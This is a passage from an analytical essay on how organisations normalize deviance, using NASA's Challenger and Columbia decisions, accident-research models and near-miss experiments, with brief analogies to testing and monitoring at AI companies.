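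The engineers had better data than they realised, but they never plotted temperature against damage for all the earlier flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had problems in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights below 63 degrees. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case because the dividing line was chosen with hindsight. Hardy was right that gas had got past rings on both warm and cold days, but he left out the 17 warm flights without joint problems.

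Vaughan believes that such a chart would have stopped the launch, but this is doubtful because Mason and his colleagues had already conceded that cold might mean more burning and judged that the joint could take it. Evidence that cold flights were damaged more often would have strengthened a point they had granted. It might have made them less sure of their safety margin, particularly as the forecast temperature was far below that of the coldest flight on the chart. But they mainly needed a reason to see damage as a failure, which they had stopped doing by January 1986.

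Meeting by telephone made matters worse. While Thiokol's managers conferred with the line on mute, people at the other two sites expected them to cancel the launch, but the engineers in Utah did not know this. When Kilminster came back with a recommendation to fly, nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that his engineers still objected. At Marshall, Ben Powers had told his superior that he supported Thiokol "100 percent", but the superior did not tell Hardy. Vaughan writes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage but not a catastrophe.

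### Where Congress and NASA's historians disagreed with the commission

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted most of the commission's findings but disagreed about the underlying cause. The commission had stressed poor communication and a flawed decision process, while the committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by top managers at NASA and its contractors, who had plenty of information about the joint and did not act on it. The committee also thought that Congress, including the committee itself, had helped create the pressure to fly more often.

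The two bodies disagreed most sharply about whether better-informed decision-makers would have stopped the launch. The commission considered it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees. The House committee found no evidence that telling Aldrich and Moore would have changed the outcome. It pointed to the morning of the launch, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, declined to give unqualified approval because of ice on the pad. Aldrich took the advice of NASA's own engineering managers and went ahead.

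The committee's argument is more convincing because it relied on what officials did before the accident, while the commission relied on what they said afterwards. Lucas is another example. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching. But he had heard before the launch that some people at Thiokol had recommended waiting for 53 degrees, and Kilminster's signed fax reassured him.

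*The Challenger Accident* goes further than the committee and says that the commission oversimplified events by dismissing the testimony of Marshall's staff. It gives more weight to the managers' own account, which was that they had studied the joint, thought it safe and told their superiors so. They were partly defending themselves after the accident had damaged their careers, but their account fits what they wrote beforehand. Mulloy later told a Senate committee that NASA had fallen into "group-think" about the rings.

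### A warm day, and a clean record

If the weather had been warm, there would have been no teleconference and so nothing to override. Thiokol had already certified the boosters, and NASA would have launched. The crew would probably have lived, and NASA would have kept flying with the same joint during a repair programme that was due to take 27 months. A later flight might have failed instead, as the failed seal of April 1985 suggests. The override reading doesn't account for this danger, which existed before anyone overruled an engineer.

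The mission before *Challenger*, in January 1986, had several postponed launch attempts at temperatures below 53 degrees, one in the low 40s. Neither McDonald nor the mission's commander could recall anyone mentioning the O-rings. McDonald also confirmed that nobody had discussed the temperature when it was below 53 during some of *Challenger*'s own earlier attempts. These may be air temperatures, and a ring can be warmer than the air, so the comparison is rough. Still, it shows that managers did not override a standing limit of 53 degrees. Engineers first proposed that limit on 27 January, and the House committee doubted that they would have done so if NASA had not asked.

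If NASA had never accepted damage to the rings, the soot found in January 1985 would have been a reason to stop flying a year before Challenger, with no need to prove a trend. Under the same cold and schedule, Thiokol's vice-presidents could not have argued that the joint would survive three times the previous burning, because any burning would have been unacceptable. To launch, they would have had to say openly that they were flying with a seal that had failed.

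Schedule pressure alone probably would not have made them do that. NASA had postponed this flight four times, most recently that same day because of crosswinds, so it did obey limits that it recognised. It was less strict about softer ones. Aldrich launched even though the weather where the boosters would come down was outside an advisory limit. That morning a manager also asked to waive the shuttle's general lower temperature limit of 31 degrees, but the air warmed up and the waiver was not needed.

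The managers' past decisions had made a launch in the cold seem acceptable, but schedule pressure also influenced the decision to launch that morning. In the first telephone discussion, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or later the next day. The crowded schedule made even that short delay seem disruptive. With more room in the schedule, the managers might have agreed to wait even without being convinced about the rings.

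The decision has some features of an emergency suspension, including a date, a signed fax and a small group responsible. But there was no crisis, and nobody argued that the flight was urgent enough to justify extra danger. Mulloy argued that the risk was essentially the same as on every flight since O-ring erosion first appeared. He and the other managers believed they were applying their usual standard. The launch therefore fits a gradual erosion of standards better, although the last step was unusually large and several people objected.

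### What remains disputed

Vaughan says that nobody broke a rule in deciding to launch, but the House committee thought Reinartz may have violated NASA's policy on flight reviews by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at the launch site, said that Marshall had always passed on such discussions before. He suspected that rivalry between NASA's centres had kept this one from Aldrich, who worked in Houston. If McDonald read the 40-degree qualification limit correctly, the launch also needed a waiver that nobody requested.

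Thiokol's motives are harder to establish. Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, while Lund said they had changed what he thought he had to prove. All accounts of their private discussion come from people who were in the room and described it after the accident had killed seven people.

Vaughan's evidence is strongest on what managers at Marshall believed about the joint and weaker on why four vice-presidents in Utah changed their minds in half an hour. She accepts that normalization may make misconduct easier in other organisations, and it could have done so here. A manager who believed the rings were safe would have found it easier to give an important customer the answer it wanted.

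## Columbia: the same pattern under a fixed deadline

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot gas entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Debris had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981. This history resembles that of the O-rings, but this time NASA was also working to a fixed date. The crew also spent two weeks in danger while people on the ground could still have acted.

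### From a ban on debris to a repair job

The tank held liquid oxygen at 297 degrees below zero Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at 423 below. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on the tank and broken off at launch. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over large areas of the tank. Workers shaped thicker foam by hand into the two bipod ramps, which covered the forward fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew.

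*Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Board's report, explains that the original specification allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone, apart from material lost through normal heating. The designers therefore gave the orbiter's heat shield almost no protection against impacts. It had to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table.

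No shuttle flight met the debris requirement. After the first one, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear *Columbia* for launch if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents per flight, 31 of them more than an inch across. During the *Challenger* inquiry, programme manager Arnold Aldrich cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

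Officials labelled such problems by type. An "in-family" problem was one that NASA had met before, analysed and understood. An "accepted risk" was a threat that NASA understood but could not completely eliminate, and whose circumstances it considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a known condition posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. Foam loss fitted none of these definitions well. It happened on most flights, and NASA did not know why. Engineers blamed gas trapped under the foam and made small holes to let it out, but tests after the accident suggested that the loss might have other causes.

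Pieces from the left bipod ramp were among the largest to hit the shuttle. The Board found seven losses:

| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp (inches) | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 × 12 | Repaired the orbiter and closed the problem |
| January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 across | Made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | 26 × 10 | One office chose "accepted flight risk", another "not a flight or safety issue" |
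| October 1992 | 8 × 4 | Did not notice until after the accident |
| March 1994 | 1 × 3 | Did not notice until after the accident |
| October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 | Asked for a study and kept flying |
| January 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6, by an estimate made during the flight | Judged it a repair matter |

NASA had flown 113 missions, but only 72 had images good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam. The ramp had lost foam on seven of those 72, or about 10 per cent. If the other flights lost foam at the same rate, the total was about eleven.

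For most of this period, NASA recorded serious debris damage as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required fixing the problem or showing it was harmless before the next launch. NASA gradually applied this rule less strictly. In 1983 officials closed the first bipod anomaly by repairing the orbiter, without correcting the cause. In March 1992 a shuttle flew before NASA had closed the debris anomaly from the previous mission. After unusually heavy damage in 1997, engineers tried fixes over nine flights with the anomaly still open, then closed it when shedding fell to an "acceptable level". The Board noted that this was merely the level NASA had been used to before. By then, managers thought of foam mainly as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights.

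NASA had also had a near miss in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap hit *Atlantis* and left 707 dents. The debris knocked off a whole tile, but the tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander later said that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. NASA changed the nose-cap material and closed the problem, although its investigators had recommended a wider effort to eliminate sources of debris.

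### The review before STS-113

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into shuttle flight STS-112, foam came off the bipod ramp for the sixth time. It hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank and tore a gouge three inches deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that decided against it. Managers instead told the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December.

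An action did not have to be finished before the next launch. That launch, STS-113, was due on 10 November, so NASA had already decided to fly before getting the study's results. The study's deadline then slipped until after the following flight, *Columbia*'s STS-107.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for flying. According to his slides, foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue. Experienced workers had applied the foam, the design and the process had not changed, and the probability of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk.

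The ramp's design had in fact changed. The other points may have been true, but they were no reason to expect the foam to stay on. If the probability was the same as before, the next tank was as likely to lose foam as earlier ones, and one of those had lost foam three weeks earlier.

NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, and had treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. The office probably based its figure on one loss among 122 ramps, a risk of just under 1 per cent. The left ramp's record across all flights with usable images gives a risk about ten times as high.

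Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the rationale and asked for an assessment of the hazard. The participants then replaced "not a safety-of-flight issue" with "accepted risk". They had conceded that foam could endanger the shuttle but approved the launch without changing the tank or updating the hazard report. The shuttle took off at night, and no camera recorded whether the ramp lost foam again.

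The Board counts this decision among those most directly linked to the accident. Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly would have required NASA to deal with it before *Columbia* flew. Because it was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at *Columbia*'s own review, and the documents from that review do not mention it. The approval also gave managers an argument to use when foam hit *Columbia*, since many of them had just accepted that flying with foam loss was safe.

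### The date of 19 February 2004

In 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget. The White House told NASA to show that it could finish a reduced version on time and within budget, or lose the chance to build anything larger. The last American part of the reduced station was a connecting module called Node 2, which NASA planned to launch on 19 February 2004.

The date was realistic when planners chose it. By late summer 2002 technical problems had used up the spare time, and NASA needed to fly ten missions in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In the programme managers' monthly briefings to NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, more than half the slides typically dealt with how many days of margin remained.

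To make up time, managers planned work over the holidays and a third daily shift. They also gave up safety margin by reducing some tests and skipping or deferring others that they had previously called requirements. In December 2002 they estimated that Node 2 would still be one to two months late, but they kept the target date.

This pressure was directly relevant to the October decision, because an In-Flight Anomaly could have delayed STS-113 past early December. The crew waiting on the station would then have exceeded its agreed limit of 180 days in orbit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but employees described a good deal of it, and the Board thought the evidence supported the employees. In its formal finding, the Board wrote more cautiously that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, including the one about the October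 foam strike.

The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because managers broke with their usual practice just when following it might have made them miss the deadline. They had believed foam was harmless for at least a decade, so the deadline cannot explain that belief, but it probably helps explain why they would not wait a few weeks to check it.

### An emergency handled by habit

Photo analysts noticed the debris strike on *Columbia* the morning after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because its lens was badly maintained. The analysts wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

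Shuttle staff made three separate requests for such images. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, on 17 January. Four days later a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, asked Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle integration in Houston. That afternoon the engineers assessing the damage agreed that they needed pictures, and their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

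Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked several managers, who said they had none, but she did not ask the engineers doing the analysis. NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that even if the images showed something, "we couldn't do anything about it".

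The engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, a phrase most of them could not define. They needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but could not get them without first showing that it was bad. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

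Without images, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater. Its makers had tested it on projectiles of up to three cubic inches, and the piece that hit *Columbia* was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and because it ignored the tiles' denser bottom layer. A similar model, based on ice impacts, predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the carbon panels on the wing's front edge. One of the team's scenarios had foam hitting the panels at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged foam too light to break through.

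The engineers also contributed to the wrong answer. On 24 January they reported that their analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, but stressed how uncertain it was. Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, told Ham's team this orally and mentioned the uncertainty. Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack said it would. The meeting minutes omitted the discussion. Three days later several engineers, including Rocha, told a manager that they agreed with the conclusion, although most of the structural engineers there still wanted images.

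By then Ham had reread the argument for flying STS-113. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to Dittemore on 21 January. She was thinking mainly about the next mission, which might be delayed if the argument was rejected. The weak argument was also a reason to worry about the crew already in orbit, but she and her colleagues kept treating the strike as a maintenance matter. *Columbia*'s commander and pilot learned of the strike from an email sent only so that a reporter's question would not surprise them.

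NASA had reacted very differently in 1988, about two months after the shuttle returned to service following *Challenger*. When mission control learned of the strike on *Atlantis*, it had the crew inspect the damage at once with a camera on the robotic arm. *Columbia* carried no arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk or military images. That made inspection harder, but managers also wanted it much less than their predecessors had in 1988.

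Looking for damage might have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out that round-the-clock shifts could have made *Atlantis* ready to launch by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. *Columbia*'s crew could have kept their air breathable until the 15th. A rescue would have needed proof of serious damage within the first week, almost no setbacks, and a willingness to expose a second crew to the same foam problem. It was far from certain to work, but nobody had investigated the possibilities before concluding that nothing could be done.

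*Columbia*'s last flight was an emergency, but managers didn't think so, and nobody suspended a safety check in response. Their rules called for the mission management team to meet every day, but it met five times in sixteen days. Managers relied on the labels NASA had given foam over twenty years to decide what kind of problem it was, and they kept treating it that way.

### How the reforms after Challenger wore away

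NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger*. It redesigned the booster joint, moved management of the programme from Houston to headquarters and created a safety office there. The Presidential Commission had wanted that office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA left each spaceflight centre with its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

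In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3 to 5 per cent a year, partly because some people thought it had overreacted to *Challenger* and added too many layers of inspection. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less oversight from NASA. The agency's independent safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice and handed most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance in 1996.

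That year it also returned management of the programme to Houston. O'Connor, who then ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure from before *Challenger*, and he resigned when he lost the argument. He came back in 2002 as head of safety and questioned the foam rationale that October. But when a colleague brought up images during *Columbia*'s flight, he deferred to the shuttle's managers.

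Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000 to 17,500. The number of NASA employees on the programme fell by more than half, including a drop from 120 to 12 at headquarters. Inflation and budget cuts reduced the programme's purchasing power by about 40 per cent over the decade.

NASA could do all this without repudiating the reforms. Each cut had a respectable argument behind it, and outside reviewers in 1994 considered the early ones a healthy tightening up. The Board found no simple answer to whether tight budgets had made the shuttle unsafe, and no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself added technical risk. But successful flights made the remaining precautions look excessive, and NASA was trying to save money partly by cutting the people who might have noticed a problem. In 2000 an expert team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA had started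 hiring again by then, and in 2002 O'Keefe moved management back to headquarters, but there was too little time before *Columbia* flew to rebuild what the programme had lost.

### Thousands of waivers

When *Columbia* took off, NASA had nearly 6,000 waivers in force for the shuttle. By June 2005 it had cut them to about 500, as Kelly (2005) reported for the newspaper Florida Today in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. Florida Today had earlier counted 1,672 waivers for flaws in systems whose failure could destroy the shuttle, twice as many as when *Challenger* was lost.

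The drop from 6,000 waivers to 500 greatly overstates how much safer the shuttle had become. Many of the cancelled waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that engineers had already redesigned. Others were duplicates, since a single type of problem could generate hundreds of waivers.

The clutter was still dangerous because it hid the waivers that mattered. A manager about to approve a launch could not read thousands of documents and work out which ones described a current threat. The 2000 expert team had warned that the number of waivers, and NASA's way of approving them, made accepted risks "invisible to space shuttle program managers in their decision-making". Approving waivers one at a time also failed to reveal their combined risk. Suppose each of the 1,672 critical waivers carried an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight. Each risk would look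 negligible, but the combined chance of losing the shuttle would be about 1 in 60.

The Board wanted NASA to match its flight schedule to its resources, photograph every shuttle in orbit, and develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield there. According to Kelly, it also recommended giving an independent group, rather than the shuttle's managers, sole authority to grant waivers. Managers responsible for the launch schedule could then no longer waive requirements themselves, as Mulloy had when he waived his own launch constraint six times before *Challenger*.

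An independent authority that controlled only waivers might not have saved *Columbia*. Managers at Dittemore's meeting chose to call the October foam loss an "action", so they didn't have to resolve the problem before launch or get a waiver. The authority would also have needed a say in how NASA classified problems, and enough staff of its own to judge them.

The Board expected resistance to its reforms from inside NASA, and the history of the waivers was some reason to expect it. Five oversight groups had already criticised the system without getting it changed. NASA had also purged its waivers once before, after *Challenger*, and most of those in force in 2003 had been in force since then.

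## Why small departures from a rule add up

NASA came to accept burned seals before *Challenger* and falling foam before *Columbia*, with mostly different people in charge. Researchers who study accidents think organisations slip this way for general reasons, and they describe several mechanisms that start from different conditions and need different remedies. The evidence that these mechanisms exist is fairly good, but how often they end in disaster is much less clear.

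### Production pressure

The best-known model of production pressure comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The company fails economically if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third.

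Inside these boundaries people have considerable freedom, because no instruction covers every situation. They keep trying slightly different ways of doing the job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers favour methods that cost less and workers favour methods that take less effort, so the changes that last gradually move the work towards the safety boundary.

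A bias toward less testing can be too small to notice. Suppose each revision of a team's test procedure adds or removes one hour of testing. If 60 per cent of the revisions remove an hour, the team will lose two hours on average over ten revisions. Chance alone could easily produce a change of three hours in either direction, so nobody could be confident of a trend. Over a hundred revisions, the average loss is twenty hours, about twice the typical random variation.

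People usually notice when they are near the other two boundaries, because the company loses money or the staff complain. The safety boundary is harder to locate without crossing it. Rasmussen therefore doubted that widening the safety margin would help, since people would probably adapt and use up the extra room. He thought a safety campaign could counter the pressure to save money, but only while the campaign continued. He preferred to locate the boundary, make it visible to workers and let them practise near it. For a release gate, that might mean planting known faults in a model and measuring how many a shortened test still catches.

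### Backups that hide lost protection

Dangerous industrial plants usually have several layers of protection, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Rasmussen pointed out that when people weaken one layer, nothing visible happens because the others still hold, so nobody learns how much protection has been lost. He thought such layers were likely to degenerate steadily wherever pressure to cut costs dominated.

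Suppose three independent checks each catch 90 per cent of dangerous faults, so that one fault in a thousand gets past all three. The staff at each check then start taking shortcuts to save time, and catch only 70 per cent. If each group assumes the other two checks are unchanged, it will calculate that three faults in a thousand now get through. The actual figure is 27 in a thousand, because all three groups have made the same assumption and each has tripled the share of faults its check misses, which multiplies the total by 27.

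Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and the company took on too many passengers. The berth did not suit the ship, and the crew was working under time pressure. People in different departments and companies made these decisions, mostly to keep costs down in their own area. None of them could easily see how little protection the others' decisions had left in place.

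Rasmussen concluded that if someone had prevented the error that set off such an accident, another error would very likely have set it off later. This is plausible for a ship that regularly sailed with so little margin, but it is very hard to test because nobody can observe the crossings the ferry would have made without that error.

### Structural secrecy

Senior managers and safety inspectors are supposed to notice when the people below them loosen a standard, but they often don't. This is partly due to structural secrecy, since they rely on conclusions from the people they oversee, as in NASA's launch reviews.

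Vaughan points out that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring erosion and the foam, so nobody could have been hiding them. People misjudged how serious these problems were. NASA's own safety staff got their funding and authority from the organisation they oversaw, and they could not run independent tests that might have contradicted its engineers. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. Safety staff generally heard about a problem only after engineers had decided it was serious, which was the judgement the staff needed to check.

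Telling people to be more honest does little about this, because they already believe what they are reporting. An overseer would have to be able to examine the hardware and repeat the tests. Structural secrecy explains why the people who could have tightened the standard again did not know that they needed to, but it doesn't explain why anyone loosened it.

### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an Air Force radar plane flying nearby was there to provide threat warning and control for the operation's aircraft, including the Black Hawks. But the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that when investigators asked the plane's officers who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, one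 answered, "No one is responsible," and another said he didn't know.

Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, used this case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to develop the idea of practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the full rules seem cumbersome. Each unit adjusts them to suit its own work, and the adjustments succeed because no other unit is involved. Then an unusual situation brings the units together, and each one acts as though the others were still following the original rules.

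In Iraq, the rules required fighters to check the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it, but the Army's helicopters regularly went in first. They also used an identification signal meant for flights outside the zone. The National Interest's *Tragedy* explains that the daily flight order had no details about the helicopters, so the radar plane's controller had none to pass to the fighter pilots. The pilots did not expect friendly helicopters there and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

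Practical drift can happen without production pressure. It requires only rules that don't fit ordinary work and groups that seldom have to rely on each other, so giving everyone more time would not fix it, although joint exercises might. An AI company could have the same problem if testers passed a doubtful model because they expected another team to monitor it after release, but that team had cut back monitoring because it trusted the tests.

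### Learning from success

Organisations also loosen rules because they are trying to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) call this fine-tuning in *Challenger*. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals. An engineer who is unsure how strong a part must be makes it stronger than seems necessary. A manager can see a margin that has never been needed as waste. After a series of successes, both become more confident, and removing a little of the margin seems reasonable.

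Each new success then appears to justify the previous cut. But launches with a large margin and launches with hardly any both count as successes, so the results don't show that the margin is shrinking. Starbuck and Milliken argue that fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until there is a serious failure. This describes what happens when people look only at whether launches succeed, but it is too strong as a general rule, since an organisation could measure the remaining margin and stop.

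Fine-tuning can happen without any production pressure, and the people doing it may sincerely regard the lower standard as better informed.

### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when NASA launched *Challenger*. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Let *p* be the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, and assume that it is the same every time and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5 per cent:

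(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A record of 24 shuttle flights without a loss could not, on its own, rule out a true loss rate of about 12 per cent, or one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. That figure is the 95 per cent upper limit, not an estimate of the actual risk. If the true rate had been higher, 24 flights in a row without a loss would have happened less than one time in twenty.

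In his appendix to the *Challenger* commission's report, Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also cited a study in which 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. Many of those rockets were new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 as a fairer figure for mature rockets. The shuttle had two boosters, which would make the risk about 1 in 25 per flight.

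| Chance of loss per flight | Basis | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 in 100 | Upper limit from the flight record | 5% |
| 1 in 25 | Mature solid rockets, two per shuttle | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Managers | 99.98% |

A run of 24 safe flights was likely if the engineers were right that about 1 flight in 100 would end in a loss, and almost certain if the managers were right that the rate was 1 in 100,000. The run should therefore have raised anyone's odds in favour of the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the loss rate was no higher than 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss, and about 300,000 to support the managers' figure. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, or about one in 68 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

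NASA had a longer run of safe flights, 87, between the two accidents. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 3.4 per cent, or about one loss in thirty flights. The evidence had improved, but it still did not justify treating the shuttle as a mature vehicle that needed less inspection.

These figures assume that every flight carries the same risk. If standards are slipping, the figures are too favorable, because the early successes came from a safer system than the one about to fly. The assumption is even worse for AI models, since each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't. Counting only losses also leaves out the most useful information, such as the burned seals found after several of those 24 flights.

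### Experiments on near misses

Some safe flights are near misses, events that avoided disaster only by luck. A near miss ought to make people more careful, because it shows the danger is real. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether it does.

In their first experiment, participants including students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated managers similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure. An organisation that judges people this way will reward a lucky manager about as much as a careful one, and neither the manager nor the organisation will have much reason to look into what nearly went wrong.

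Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near miss were more likely to choose the riskier option than people who did not know of one. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

It can be rational to lower that estimate a little after surviving. Suppose you think a storm is equally likely to be a mild type that wrecks one ship in ten or a severe type that wrecks four in ten. Your estimate of the risk is then 25 per cent. If you get through one such storm, the mild type becomes more likely, and your estimate for another storm of the same type should fall to 22 per cent. If you had already known the exact odds, it should not fall at all. This kind of learning justifies only a small change after one lucky escape, and Dillon and Tinsley thought it did not fully explain the riskier choices.

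Dillon and Tinsley's explanation differs from that of Starbuck and Milliken, who think success changes what people believe about the odds. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, a manager in a safety review could report the same estimate of risk as last year and still be more willing to go ahead. Reviewers would have to ask what level of risk the manager accepted in the past and why that level has changed.

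How people interpret a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, calls these two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable". In a resilient near miss, people believe that their own good work prevented the accident, and in a vulnerable one they credit luck. According to AIHA, most people find near misses reassuring.

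People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale of this tendency, developed with 298 people recruited online. Scores helped predict how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. A review board might therefore react quite differently to the same event depending on its members.

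These experiments include comparison groups, which accident investigations lack, but participants responded to written scenarios and had little at stake. The experiments support one step of the process, in which people become bolder after escaping harm. They do not show that such steps accumulate over years, or that colleagues and formal reviews would fail to correct them.

### What 33 studies of risky industries add

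Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and other dangerous workplaces. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 different papers. They kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare and nine about energy, chemicals and similar industries.

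Several of the cases resemble the shuttle's. Train drivers had come to interpret signals in a way that let them run faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Experienced pilots became used to bad weather and took more risks in it than less experienced pilots.

The review also describes how safety itself can start the process. A new organisation usually worries most about causing an accident. If its precautions work, accidents become rare, and managers start to worry more about precautions that seem to waste time. New protective equipment can have a similar effect, because workers who feel better protected may skip older precautions. An AI company that added a new monitoring system might likewise feel able to shorten its tests, and could end up no safer than before.

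Sedlar and colleagues combined these findings into a cycle much like Vaughan's, in which production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and badly designed procedures all affect how quickly people get used to a risk. The cycle can stop if someone responds to early warnings, but Sedlar and colleagues rightly call their framework preliminary.

Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual and mainly discuss the idea instead of testing it. Many of the others are case studies or analyses of incident reports. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess the papers' quality, since such tools don't suit conceptual work. Instead, they accepted a paper's presence in an academic database as a sign of quality. They also left out 20 papers because they could not get the full text.

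The search terms are a bigger problem. The team looked for papers that used phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and removed those that did not apply the idea to a high-risk industry, so it was bound to find normalization in whatever industries the papers covered. The search would have missed a hospital that loosened a rule without harm, or one where staff noticed the change and reversed it, unless someone had written about the case in those terms. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as a sign that these dynamics are a general feature of organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure, but this search cannot support that conclusion.

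### Cases chosen because they ended badly

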